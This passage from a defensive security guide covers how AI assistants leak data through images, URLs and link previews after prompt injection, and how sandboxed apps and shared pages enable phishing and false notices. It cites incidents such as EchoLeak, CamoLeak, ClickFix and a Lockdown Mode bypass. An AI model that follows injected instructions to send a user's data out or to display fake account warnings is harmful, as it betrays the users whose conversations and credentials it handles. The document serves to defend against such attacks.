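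The more common weakness is a permitted server that passes data on, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. GitHub had this problem years earlier. By 2017 it had cut its list of permitted image sources to a handful, but three belonged to outside services, and Cure53 found leaks through two of them. Google Analytics recorded text from image addresses for its customers, and anyone could become a customer. Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, would fetch a substitute picture from an address included in the request. GitHub then removed all the outside services from the list.

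The builder should therefore check whether each server on the list fetches other addresses on request, and whether a stranger can open an account there and read what it records. Most builders won't know this about a large service with hundreds of features, which is a good reason to permit only servers they run themselves.

A CSP also doesn't control where an ordinary link leads, and CentralCSP's *Connection-Allowlist* notes that no browser supports the CSP rule for WebRTC, a technology for direct connections used in video calls. West's *Connection Allowlists* proposes a single list that would govern all of a page's connections to other servers. As of August 2026, Chrome had tested the feature and planned to ship it, while Firefox and Safari had given no sign of support, according to CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser*. The feature is worth trying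 in report-only mode, but a product can't depend on it yet.

### An image proxy

A product that needs images from the wider web can fetch them through a proxy. The outside server then receives the request from the proxy, without the reader's IP address or browser type. This would have hidden most of what the images in ChatGPhish revealed. But a proxy that fetches any URL on request will send private text to the attacker as reliably as the browser would, because the text is in the URL.

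GitHub's proxy, Camo, avoids this by fetching only signed addresses. The signature is a code that GitHub's server calculates from the complete address and a secret key. When GitHub moved profile pictures to Camo, its server had every address before it built the page, so it could sign them in advance.

A chat product loses this protection if its server signs every address the model writes, because some of those addresses may contain private text. The server should sign only addresses that it received from another source, such as a list of search results. Even then, the model's choice among signed pictures can reveal information, as CamoLeak showed. A stricter proxy would download all the candidate pictures before the model chooses any, so that displaying one causes no new outside request, but this wastes bandwidth on pictures that nobody sees.

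The proxy must also refuse addresses inside the company's own network, or outsiders could use it to reach internal servers. A reviewer can find leaks through the proxy in its log of outgoing requests, but not by watching the browser, which contacts only the proxy.

### Domain allowlists compared with instructions to the model

Many assistants also have tools that open web pages from the company's servers, where the browser's CSP has no effect. A builder can restrict such a tool to a domain allowlist or try to get the model to ignore instructions in web pages. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches.

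One experiment used an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. The agent was asked to summarise a web page containing instructions to send a secret to another server. Each of nine set-ups was run 30 times, for a total of 270 runs.

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| System prompt telling the model to treat web content as data and never as commands | 20 |
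| Tags around the web content marking it as untrusted | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 |
| Blocking suspicious destinations | 0 |
| Blocking addresses that contain words such as "password" | 0 |
| Blocking addresses that contain random-looking text | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 |

The system prompt helped, but the data still got out in two thirds of the runs. The drop from 20 runs to 17 when the researchers added the tags could easily be chance. With the allowlist on, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt.

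That zero was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The test could not have caught data leaking through a permitted site. The zeros for the two filters on the address's text are harder to interpret. The model tried to send data in only 7 runs with the word filter and in none with the other, even though these filters act after the model has written its request. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it could have detected the monitoring.

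A larger model might follow the system prompt more often, so the 20 and the 17 are weak evidence about current products. The network controls should keep their advantage, because they work whether or not the model follows instructions. A builder should still write the system prompt, since it takes little effort, but shouldn't rely on it for protection.

### OpenAI's public-address check

OpenAI judged lists of trusted sites insufficient for ChatGPT, for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link that passes a check of its first domain can still end on an attacker's server. A strict list would also leave out most of the web, so users would see frequent warnings about harmless pages and learn to click through them. The second objection is weaker for a specialised product, whose users may need only a dozen sites.

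OpenAI published its alternative in January 2026. A crawler, which collects web pages as a search engine does, builds an index of public addresses without access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT loads it. If not, the software either has ChatGPT try a different website or warns the user before anything opens.

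Suppose ChatGPT is about to open a newspaper article. The article's URL was public before the conversation began, so it can't contain anything from the conversation. If an injected instruction makes the model add the user's email address to the end of the URL, the check fails because the new URL is not in the index, even though the domain is the same. Redirects also matter less, because a URL that was already public contains no private text to pass on.

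This works only if the crawler is independent of users' conversations. If it collected addresses from conversations, one user's private data could enter the index and count as public.

The check will also stop some legitimate requests, because the index may not yet include an article published a minute ago and may never include a parcel-tracking page or a document shared by private link. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in deep research.

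OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. It doesn't promise that a page is accurate, or that it is free of harmful instructions and attempts to deceive the reader.

When OpenAI introduced its first check in 2023, it didn't make clear how the check decided which addresses were safe. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison found it a bit odd that the company hadn't simply blocked images from other domains. Rehberger found several ways around the check. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he dates the stronger version to about August 2025 and calls it a significant improvement, though not a complete solution. Small leaks remain possible, and he suggests making them harder by keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address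 twice in one session.

Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. This has happened before, when ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked the earlier version. A builder can reduce the risk by making all requests go through one shared piece of code, so that new features get the check automatically.

Few builders can maintain an index of the web, but they can restrict the sources from which an agent may take addresses. Willison reported in July 2026 on an attack that used Claude's page-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This takes much less work than maintaining an index, but the agent can no longer follow a link from a contents page to the chapter it needs.

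### Links that the user clicks

Users can refuse to open a link, but to decide sensibly they need to see where it leads.

Showing the full address is difficult because the user needs the domain, near the beginning, to spot a phishing site and the rest of the address to spot a leak. The rest may be long, and a phone screen will probably cut it off. A good display would put the domain on its own line and separately list any information from the conversation that the address contains. OpenAI's Safe Url does something similar when it shows the user what an address would send.

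When ChatGPT can't verify a link, it can display a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". It shows the address with a warning that the link may share information from the conversation with another site, and lets the user copy or open the link. The warning about leaks is clear, but users may conclude that a link without the dialog is safe, when it may lead to a phishing page that the crawler has already seen.

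Mozilla switched links off by default in the AI chat window it was building for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Add rendering-layer URL validation for AI Window chat messages*, the developers first planned to search the model's raw text for addresses. They dropped this plan because their search and the Markdown renderer could disagree about what counted as a link, so a user might be able to click an unchecked link. The version for Firefox 150 checks the links in the rendered page instead. A link works only if its address is on a trusted list, and other links become plain text.

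The first plan would also have let answers through unchecked if the checking code failed, but the final version keeps links off in that case. Mozilla's developers then found that looking up addresses after displaying each message delayed the links, so the browser now sends the list to the chat window in advance.

Mozilla keeps a separate list for each browser tab, and the chat window combines the current tab's list with those of any tabs the user mentions. The code also prevents a page from adding another site's address to the list through its hidden description. This approach suits questions about pages already open, but it wouldn't suit a research assistant, whose users want links to pages they haven't seen.

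Whichever method the builder chooses, the application should show warnings sparingly, or users will ignore them. It should warn only when an address may contain private data or leads somewhere the label doesn't suggest, and show the domain unobtrusively beside all other links.

### A worked review

Suppose a letting agency gives its 40 employees an assistant, Keyring, that reads tenants' emails and the agency's files, searches the web and displays photographs of flats. Employees use it in a browser, in a phone app and through Slack. Each of Keyring's faults would be easy to make in a real product.

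The reviewer begins with images, which Keyring displays from any server because the developers wanted photos of flats to appear. Those photos are all on the agency's own storage, so the reviewer limits images to that source. Employees then get links to maps instead of embedded maps.

Raw HTML is correctly disabled. The sanitiser has a sensible allowlist but runs only when the answer is complete, so the reviewer has the developers run it on all the text received so far before each screen update.

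Keyring's CSP restricts only scripts. It has neither `img-src` nor `default-src`, so it allows images from anywhere. The reviewer replaces it with the policy in the table above, runs the new policy in report-only mode for a week, adds an entry for a font it had left out, and then confirms that the browser is enforcing the policy.

The developers want the policy to permit every address at the cloud company that stores the photos. The reviewer refuses, because anyone can rent space there and may be able to see which addresses people request from that space. The policy names only the agency's own storage address.

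Keyring also has an image proxy, left over from an earlier design, that signs any address in an answer. Nobody needs it now, so the developers remove it.

The web tool is the hardest part to secure. Its only protection is a system prompt instruction never to send out tenants' data, and the results from Lan and colleagues suggest that this won't work. A domain allowlist would stop the leaks but make general research impossible. The reviewer decides to restrict the tool only once a chat has read tenants' emails or the agency's files. It may then open only a short list of sites, such as the local council's, and addresses that the employee typed. The tool checks the destination again after every redirect. Chats with no private material can browse freely. Employees will sometimes have to start a second chat, and some will complain about it.

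Keyring warns about every outside link. If each employee opens 25 a day, the agency sees 1,000 warnings a day, nearly all about harmless pages. The reviewer keeps the warning only for addresses that don't exactly match one in the employee's message or in a source that Keyring has read. If 2% of links don't match, each employee sees a warning about once every two days. The domain appears beside every link, because an address copied exactly from a scammer's email would not trigger a warning.

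In Slack, a link preview would request the address before anyone clicked. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, passes on Rehberger's advice that an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts, and Keyring's developers do so. The reviewer confirms the change with PromptArmor's test for particular combinations of agent and messaging app. The phone app renders answers with its own code and ignores the CSP, so the developers have to build the image rule into that code too.

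The reviewer then asks who else sees the answers. The developers read them in a log viewer that displays Markdown, including images. PromptArmor described a case in which an application blocked a malicious image, but a log viewer later displayed it. Keyring's log viewer now shows plain text.

Finally, the reviewer asks Keyring to display a picture from a test server in the browser, on a phone, in Slack and in the log viewer. The software may request the picture even if it doesn't show it, so the reviewer checks the test server's log for requests, both while the answer is arriving and afterwards. The reviewer then checks that a photograph of a flat still appears.

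## Isolating generated web pages and third-party apps inside the assistant

A sanitiser protects a chat window by removing code from the model's answer, but a calculator, quiz or booking form needs code to work. ChatGPT's Canvas and Claude's Artifacts let the model write such pages, and both assistants can also display apps from other companies, such as an airline's seat map. These pages and apps can collect what the user types, respond to clicks and change their appearance after anyone has reviewed them. The assistant's software therefore runs their code inside a *sandboxed frame*, a box within the web page that separates its content from the rest of the page and from the user's account.

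Third-party apps often connect to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. An extension called MCP Apps, whose specification became stable in January 2026, lets those tools display web pages in the chat. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) describes how an assistant should isolate these pages.

### How the isolation works

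The assistant first loads the app from a separate *origin*. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a page's address. Browsers prevent code on one origin from reading another origin's pages, cookies or stored data. If an app ran on the assistant's own origin, its code could read the user's conversations and act with the user's login. MCP Apps therefore requires browser-based assistants to use a different origin for apps.

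The frame also restricts the app through the browser's sandbox setting, which blocks almost everything by default, including scripts, forms and new windows. The builder then permits what the app needs. MCP Apps uses two nested frames. The assistant's company controls the outer frame, which loads the supplier's HTML into the inner one and passes messages back and forth. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the app cannot access the assistant's page, cookies or storage.

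The outer frame has permission to run scripts and to keep its own origin. This is safe only because that origin differs from the assistant's. If the two were the same, code in the frame could remove the sandbox, so a builder who copies the settings without using a second domain gets almost no protection.

The frame also has its own CSP, which by default blocks all connections to outside servers. The supplier can declare the servers that the app needs, and the assistant may refuse some of them but must not allow any others. If hostile code gets into an honest supplier's app, the policy stops it from sending data to an undeclared server. The policy does little against a dishonest supplier, who will declare a server of their own. Anthropic also warns that declaring a server for images lets that server provide scripts, which can be more than the supplier intends.

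The app communicates with the assistant only through structured messages, which the assistant's software can check, log or refuse. An app can request to use one of its supplier's tools, open a link or take up more of the screen. It can also add a message to the chat in the user's role, and the specification doesn't require the assistant to ask the user first. Another type of message gives the model text to read in later turns, and the assistant doesn't have to show that text to the user. A contained app can therefore still give the model instructions, and the model might repeat a false alert in its own answer, outside the frame. A builder should let the user approve any message sent in their name and record the app as the source of everything else it sends.

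Suppliers must declare their HTML in advance. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), counts this as a layer of security because the assistant's company can review the page before displaying it. The company can also store a fingerprint of the approved HTML to detect later changes. But the text inside the page usually arrives afterwards from the supplier's server, so a reviewer who approves an empty message box hasn't seen the messages it will display.

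### What a contained page can still do

These restrictions don't affect what the page looks like, so even a fully contained frame can show a login form with Google's logo or a warning that the user's account is locked. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that apps can display misleading content, and recommend that assistants clearly mark the frame's boundaries.

In *From Helper to Adversary*, a study for the security company Eye Security, Tas (2026) asked Gemini to generate a login screen, and the result looked professional. But anyone who opened the shared link first saw a pop-up explaining that another person had created the app and advising them to keep personal information private. ChatGPT's version looked dated, so Tas pasted Gemini's code into ChatGPT's Canvas and shared that. The only warning there was a small note at the top that a user had generated the content.

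The isolation did interfere with password theft. When Tas filled in the form and pressed the button, ChatGPT showed a request to let the page connect to the network, with the address and a warning not to allow anything unfamiliar. Tas expected most people to refuse, but didn't test this on users. Someone who believes they are logging in may well expect the page to need a connection.

Tas then disguised the page as a staff survey with a fake check that the visitor was human. In this scam, known as ClickFix, clicking the checkbox copied a command to the clipboard, and the page displayed instructions to paste it into a Windows system box. It worked on the test computer without a network warning because the page itself didn't need to connect to anything.

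Claude refused to adapt the code for the same attack, although Tas suspected that a persistent attacker might persuade it. These attempts show that a network restriction doesn't also restrict the clipboard, but they come from one researcher and can't establish how reliably any of the three products resists misuse.

OpenAI told Tas that the report fell outside its bug bounty programme because it concerned phishing rather than a technical vulnerability. The limit is reasonable for a programme that pays for technical flaws, but someone else at the company still has to deal with the phishing. Tas knew of no criminal use of shared canvases at the time. The LLMShare campaign, which used a page of this kind for its false outage notice, became known four months later.

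A builder could deny clipboard access to pages that strangers have shared. Copy buttons on legitimate pages would stop working, but visitors could still select and copy the text themselves. A scammer could ask them to do that too, so the restriction would make the scam more awkward without preventing it.

### Apps that supply their own HTML

Companies that accept HTML from outside developers rely on rules for those developers and on the interface they draw around each app. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover plugins, OpenAI's current name for the apps in ChatGPT's public directory. Developers must verify their identity and may not impersonate anyone, imply that OpenAI made or endorses the plugin, or collect passwords, login codes or other credentials.

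Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines* prohibit imitation more specifically. An app should not draw chat bubbles, system notifications, permission dialogs or anything that resembles the assistant's text box. These are good rules, but the browser can't enforce them, and an attacker who has taken over an approved app will ignore them.

The name and logo around the app are more dependable, as long as the assistant's own software draws them. According to OpenAI's *UI guidelines*, ChatGPT always adds the app's name and logo before displaying it, so developers shouldn't include the logo in their own content. Claude can show an icon that the supplier provides, but Anthropic sets conditions, including that the tool's title must not contain "Claude" or "Anthropic".

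Both companies also want apps to blend in. OpenAI tells developers to use ChatGPT's system fonts, even in full-screen mode, and not to change its text colours. Anthropic explains how to make an app's background transparent so that the chat shows through, and how to request a frame without a border. Claude omits the border by default on the web but not on phones. The specification lets an app state whether it prefers a border.

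Apps look better without borders, and some layouts, such as a row of pictures that the user swipes through, also work better. But omitting the border conflicts with the advice to mark the frame's boundaries clearly. Without one, a false notice in Claude's font and on Claude's background is hard for users to recognize as false. The assistant could put a thin border and the supplier's name on every third-party app, whatever the app requests. Designers would probably object, but the app would function the same way.

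An app can request access to the camera, microphone, location or clipboard, which the assistant can grant or refuse. Claude's Android app gives these apps no access to the camera, microphone or location. On iOS, an app can use the camera or microphone after the user agrees. OpenAI tells developers not to request precise locations through their tools, and to rely instead on the approximate location that ChatGPT shares.

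An app can also go full screen only if the assistant allows it. ChatGPT and Claude both keep their message box visible over a full-screen app and provide their own close button. These controls remind users that they are still in a chat, but they don't prove that the content comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. A user could easily think they do, since a false warning between two genuine controls looks like part of the product.

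OpenAI also lets plugins embed whole pages from the supplier's own domain, including existing editors and administration screens, so developers don't have to rebuild software they already have. The developer has to explain what each page does and who controls its domain. But the supplier can change a page after OpenAI has approved it, so one review isn't enough.

### Interfaces made from approved components

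A2UI, an open project from Google, uses no third-party HTML. In an example from Google's *Introducing A2UI*, a user uploads a photo, and a remote agent sends the application a description of a form for a landscaping business. The application draws the form from a *catalog* of components its developers have approved, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The description contains no code to run, so the application doesn't need to sandbox it.

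The application also controls how the components look. Version 1.0 of the A2UI specification removed brand colours from the protocol and left all styling to the application's theme. The components appear in a *surface*, a region of the application's interface. An agent could use the camera or fill the screen only if the application's developers had provided a component or surface for that.

Google Cloud claims that this design prevents a remote agent from injecting arbitrary code or stealing credentials through a widget. It does prevent code injection, as long as the approved components have no bugs. But if the catalog contains an ordinary text field, an agent can still steal credentials by labeling the field "Password" and waiting for the user to fill it in.

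A2UI may even make false notices more convincing, because it gives an agent the platform's real fonts and buttons, which a scammer writing HTML would have to copy. Google lists it as an advantage that an agent's output always feels native to the application. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who expected "UI impersonation attacks", among other problems.

The design does make such attacks easier to check for. Labels arrive as text, so the application can reject a field for entering a password or login code. An HTML page could draw the same label as a picture, which a text filter would miss. Attackers will try other wording, so the filter won't catch everything. The developers can also reserve one style of warning banner for the platform and leave it out of the catalog. Image components still need the same restrictions on outside servers as images in ordinary answers.

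| | MCP Apps and the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic | A2UI |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier sends | HTML and code, which run in a sandboxed frame | A description of components from the application's catalog |
| Branding | The assistant adds the app's name or icon, and the app should match the assistant's style | The application's own theme determines the style |
| Permissions | The app requests access to devices or the clipboard, and the assistant decides | The agent can use only what the approved components offer |
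| Full screen | The app requests it, and the assistant keeps its message box and close button visible | The application decides which areas the agent can fill |
| Remaining risk of deception | The page can draw almost anything inside its frame | False text can appear in the application's genuine style |

A2UI suits forms, lists and simple charts. It can't easily support a game or a photo editor unless the application's developers have already built the component for it. InfoQ reports a complaint on Reddit that "every UI will become the same". That is a fair objection to A2UI as a general way of building apps, but a bank or hospital might accept uniformity in return for an interface that its staff can review in full.

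### Lockdown Mode and the HTML preview flaw

In an ordinary chat, a user can let a Canvas page connect to the network, as Tas's test showed. According to OpenAI, users can't approve network access for code in Canvas while Lockdown Mode is on. This protects people who would have clicked "Allow" by mistake.

OpenAI describes the mode as deterministic, meaning that software turns off the risky features regardless of what the model has read or decided to do. The company lists unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques among the remaining risks.

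Researchers at the security company Check Point found such a technique in 2026. ChatGPT can preview HTML that appears in a code block. The preview ran in sandboxed frames that were supposed to keep it away from the application's data and stop it from contacting outside servers without consent, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

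The boundary failed at pop-up windows. ChatGPT's own code intercepted a preview's attempts to open one, but the browser's sandbox settings still permitted pop-ups and let them run without the sandbox's restrictions. Check Point found a way to open a window that the interception missed. Content in that window could send chat data to an attacker, even with Lockdown Mode on. In the desktop app, the attack required no click.

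The window had no frame around it and could also display anything the attacker wanted, such as a fake ChatGPT update with a link to malware. The same flaw could therefore cause both a leak and a false notice. An attacker could deliver the hostile page through a custom GPT, a shared chat or a prompt that they persuaded the victim to use.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, but The Hacker News's report of 5 November doesn't describe the fix. The usual fix for this type of flaw is to remove the sandbox's permission to open windows, so that the browser blocks every attempt. Code that intercepts attempts, by contrast, has to anticipate every way to open a window. If a preview needs to open links, it can send a request through the message channel to the assistant's software, which can block the request in Lockdown Mode.

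A week earlier, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. If a victim opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran as chatgpt.com with access to the victim's logged-in session, and could take over the account. Serving previews from a separate origin should prevent this. The two flaws are a reason to turn off previews of strangers' HTML in a high-security mode. Users would have to read the code or open it elsewhere, which most people who need such a mode could probably tolerate.

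### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can test most of these boundaries with a harmless app that has a bright orange background, a fake account warning and a password field. The colour shows which part of the screen the app controls. The reviewer should open the app in a browser, in the desktop program and on a phone, because each may build the frame differently.

The reviewer should first check whether the app can cover the assistant's own interface. A browser won't let a frame draw outside its rectangle, but the assistant may let the app choose the rectangle's size. MCP Apps allows an assistant to leave an app's height unlimited, so an app in the chat column could fill the whole visible area without requesting full-screen mode. The assistant should set a maximum height. The reviewer should then try every display mode the product offers, including any floating window, and confirm that the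 close button still works and stays on top. The app should not be able to use the browser's own full-screen feature, which can hide even the address bar.

The border and the supplier's name need to stay visible during normal use. To test this, the reviewer can request a borderless frame, switch to dark mode, scroll halfway down a tall app and give the app a very long name. If the name appears only at the top, it will be out of view when the user reaches a password field at the bottom. Keeping the name fixed at the edge of the visible area solves this but takes up a line of the screen, which matters most on a phone. The reviewer should also name the app "Account Security" and see whether the company's approval process flags the name.

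To test the password field, the reviewer types a made-up password and checks whether it reaches the supplier's server, the conversation or the text that the model reads. An assistant that accepts only approved components can block password fields. One that accepts HTML can't reliably detect them, so the company should reject apps that contain them during review and open any genuine login in a separate browser window, where the user can see the address. Once the reviewer has confirmed that the company's own apps and its partners' apps follow this rule, the company can tell users that no app inside the chat will ever ask for a password.

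Finally, the reviewer should have the test app try to open a new window, write to the clipboard and contact an undeclared server, first in an ordinary chat and then in any high-security mode. The reviewer should also check the frame's sandbox settings separately. If they permit new windows, and only the assistant's code stops the app from opening one, the product has the same weakness Check Point found in ChatGPT, even if the test app fails to exploit it.

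## Labelling where each part of an answer came from

A border and a name can identify an app inside the assistant, but most of what an assistant displays has no such border. One answer may combine the model's wording, a sentence from a stranger's email and a figure from the company's billing system. Readers use labels to tell whether a machine wrote the text, which source its content came from, and whether it is a message from the company that runs the service. A label can be correct about one of these and still leave the reader mistaken about another.

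### One screen with three kinds of text

Suppose an assistant called Pell displays "AI-generated" at the top of every answer. A user asks whether their travel insurance covers a cancelled ferry. Pell reads the insurer's policy and a travel forum, where someone has planted a false account warning.

| Text on the screen | Did a machine write it? | Where did the content come from? | Is Pell's company speaking? |
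|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer: "Your policy covers cancelled ferries" | Yes | The insurer's policy | No |
| In the answer: "Confirm your Pell account by Friday or lose your chats" | Yes | A stranger's forum post | No |
| Below the answer: "3 messages left today" | No, the software fills in a fixed sentence | The company's usage records | Yes |

The "AI-generated" label is correct for both sentences in the answer, but the user knows which company runs the AI and may reasonably take the account warning as a message from that company. A citation to the forum would also be correct, but some users would read the link as evidence for the warning.

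The confusion can also make people ignore a genuine notice. If Pell's company uses a model to write its billing reminders, the label "AI-generated" is accurate on a real reminder, but a user who has learned to distrust AI text may ignore it and miss a payment.

### Labels on quoted text

An *origin label* is a mark the interface draws to show who wrote a piece of displayed content. It is most reliable when the application copies the passage. The model gives the passage's position in a document, and the application takes the words from its stored copy and displays them in a box under the author's name. Because the model never retypes the passage, it can't change the words or attribute them to someone else. Senders choose their own display names, so for an email the box should also show the address.

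If the model's answer already contains a quotation, the software can search the sources for the same words and draw the box only when it finds an exact match. Searching for matching text could also expose some planted alerts, though it would miss reworded ones. In Permiso's ChatGPhish tests, the false alert appeared in the answer in much the same words as on the web page, so the software could have found it and put the page's address beside it.

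Many renderers display Markdown quotations as an indented block with a line down the side. If origin labels look like that, the model can imitate them and produce a convincing fake quotation from the user's bank. Developers should give origin labels a style that Markdown can't create.

### Citations

To create a citation, the model usually writes a marker after a sentence, and the software turns the marker into a link. If the software accepts markers only for documents it retrieved during the chat, an invented source can't become a working citation. The model can still cite a real source that doesn't support the sentence, or type "Source: Pell Help Centre" as ordinary text. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a genuine link, but the policy on the linked page contradicted the chatbot's answer.

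Citations to the company's own help pages are the riskiest kind, because a real help page cited beneath a false account warning makes the warning look official. A builder could display help pages only as exact quotations, though answers to simple product questions would then read more stiffly.

### Why a paraphrase has no exact record of its sources

When an answer paraphrases its sources, as most do, the software can't work out exactly which words came from which source. The application joins the user's question and all the sources into one sequence. To produce each word, the model runs a calculation over that sequence and everything it has written so far, using patterns it learned in training. The calculation doesn't record which document led to the word, and often no single document did.

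Suppose Pell reads a timetable update cancelling Tuesday's morning ferry, a weather report of gales that morning, and a news story that mentions both. It writes, "Gales stopped Tuesday's morning ferry." The news story alone would have been enough to produce this sentence, and the other two sources together probably would have been too.

Engineers can estimate where each part of an answer came from by asking the model to cite its sources as it writes, but the citations are also model output and can be wrong. They can also have a second model judge which sources support each finished sentence. This is useful for checking facts, but it measures support rather than origin, so it may credit a page that the first model ignored. It also rates a planted alert as fully supported, because the alert appears in one of the sources.

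A more direct test is to remove one source, run the model again and see whether the sentence changes. In the ferry example, removing any one source would probably leave the sentence unchanged, so the test wouldn't trace it to any of them. The engineers could remove sources in combination, but ten sources allow 1,023 combinations, and the model would have to write a new answer for each. Models also vary their wording from run to run, so some changes would be due to chance.

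The application has a record of exactly which documents it gave the model, so it can display "Pell read one policy and one forum page before writing this", which is true whatever the answer contains. It can also mark any answer written after the model read text from outsiders. This mark would be more informative in an assistant that mostly reads a company's own files than in a web search tool, where nearly every answer would have it and users would soon stop noticing it.

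### An area where only the company can write

None of these labels shows whether a message comes from the company. The company can show this by reserving part of the window for its own messages, such as a bar between the conversation and the text box. Its software draws the bar, and the renderer keeps model output out of it. The model can copy a notice's wording, but the copy will appear in the scrolling answer.

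This works only if the company moves all its notices into the bar. As long as Gemini's summaries contain the words "suspicious link removed", users have to accept that some genuine notices appear inside answers. The software could instead display "1 link removed from this answer" in the bar, with a button that scrolls to where the link was, though this is slightly less convenient than a note in the text.

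Offers to upgrade belong there too, because scammers have an obvious reason to imitate messages that ask for money. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can avoid ads by accepting lower limits, and when they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. But a company that fills the bar with sales offers will teach users to ignore it, so security notices should look different and stay until the user dismisses them.

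### Names, badges and warnings on other people's work

The interface also displays the names of third-party chatbots, but strangers choose many of them. Scammers didn't need the model to forge anything, because the interface itself displayed "Plus 5.6" and "Shared by Apple Support" in a part of the screen that the model couldn't have forged.

A badge for builders whose identity the company has checked would help somewhat. The explanation behind the badge should make clear that this check doesn't cover whether the bot is honest. The software should also reject names containing ticks or similar symbols, since anyone can type those. Because the model can still put a tick in its reply, the badge should appear only in a fixed place beside the name.

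Plain words may work better than a symbol. The label "Not made by OpenAI" beside a bot's name directly addresses the mistake that the "Plus 5.6" victims made. The label should stay visible throughout the chat, because a notice on the opening screen soon scrolls away.

Warnings on user-made pages have a similar weakness. The company's software draws the warning outside the page's frame, so the page's code can't remove it, but the page can display its own banner just below the warning to contradict it. The standard warning on Claude artifacts did not stop the July campaign that Huntress investigated.

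### Separating advertisements from answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. The ads appear below the answer, visually separated from it and labelled as sponsored. They run on separate systems from the model, and by default the model can't see them. This is a sound design because OpenAI can label ads by their source and doesn't have to detect them by their wording.

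The model could type "Sponsored" itself, but a missing label is the more likely problem. If a web page contains hidden instructions to recommend a product and the model follows them, the recommendation works like an ad even though nobody paid OpenAI for it. The ad system has no record of the recommendation, so can't label it.

A user can select "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares the ad with the model. OpenAI states that advertisers don't influence the resulting answers, but the model is still reading an outsider's text, and the application should treat that text with the same suspicion as a web page. Users can also message some advertisers. If ChatGPT shows their replies, every reply would need the advertiser's name, or users could think the assistant wrote it.

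OpenAI is also testing ads that show several pictures while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. A user waiting for a picture could easily mistake the ad for it, so the "sponsored" label has to be large enough to prevent this.

The "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid for the space, but not whether a machine wrote the ad or whether the advertiser is posing as OpenAI. OpenAI has to catch impersonation when it reviews the ad.

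### Copied text, screenshots, voice and small screens

Labels that work in the original window often disappear when the text goes somewhere else.

| Label | When someone copies the text | When software reads the answer aloud | On a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around a quotation | The box disappears, but the software can add the author's name to the copied text | The software can announce where the quotation begins and ends | A long email address may not fit |
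| Citation | A link may survive, but a bare number means nothing elsewhere | Web addresses are tedious to hear, so the software will probably skip them | Small numbers are hard to tap |
| Company's reserved area | The words survive without their position | There is no equivalent | The bar takes a line from the chat |
| Bot's name or badge | Usually lost | The software can speak the name before the first reply | The software should shorten the name and keep "Not made by OpenAI" |
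| Warning on a user-made page | Usually lost | The listener may hear it once, before the page | It may scroll out of view |
| "Sponsored" | Lost if the user selects only the ad's text | The software has to speak it before the ad | A tall ad can push it off the screen |

A screenshot includes any labels on the screen, but the person who took it can crop them out or edit them. They can also ask the model to write a false notice and take a screenshot of it. No label should count as proof outside the application. Someone who receives a picture of an account warning should look for the warning on their own account page.

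Labelling is hardest in voice conversations, because answers and notices usually reach the listener in the same voice. A second voice for notices helps only if the model can't produce it, and some models generate speech directly and can change how they sound. A builder can avoid the problem by showing account notices on the screen after the conversation instead of speaking them, although a blind user would then need a screen reader to hear them.

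### What a signed image proves

Another approach is to attach a signed record to the content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for such records, which it calls *Content Credentials*. A record can list the tool that made a file, whether AI generated it, later edits, and any earlier files that went into it. The tool also adds a fingerprint of the file to the record, and the tool's maker or another certificate holder signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the one in the record if someone has altered the file since.

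The check establishes who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed, but not that what the picture shows is true or that the signer is sending a message. Suppose Pell's company signs every image its model generates, and a scammer asks for a picture of an account warning with Pell's logo. The picture comes with a valid credential in the company's name. A careful recipient who checks it will learn that the company's model made the picture, and may wrongly conclude that the company sent the warning.

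The credential also covers only the image file. It does not authenticate the text above the image in a chat, and a screenshot of the chat is a new file without the original credential.

A company could also sign its text notices, which would help someone who received one outside the application. Inside the application, the user would still need to see the result of the signature check, and the model could write "signature valid" in its answer. The result would therefore have to appear in an area that only the company's software controls, and a notice displayed there wouldn't need a signature.

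### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about whether a machine made something. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its requirements, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

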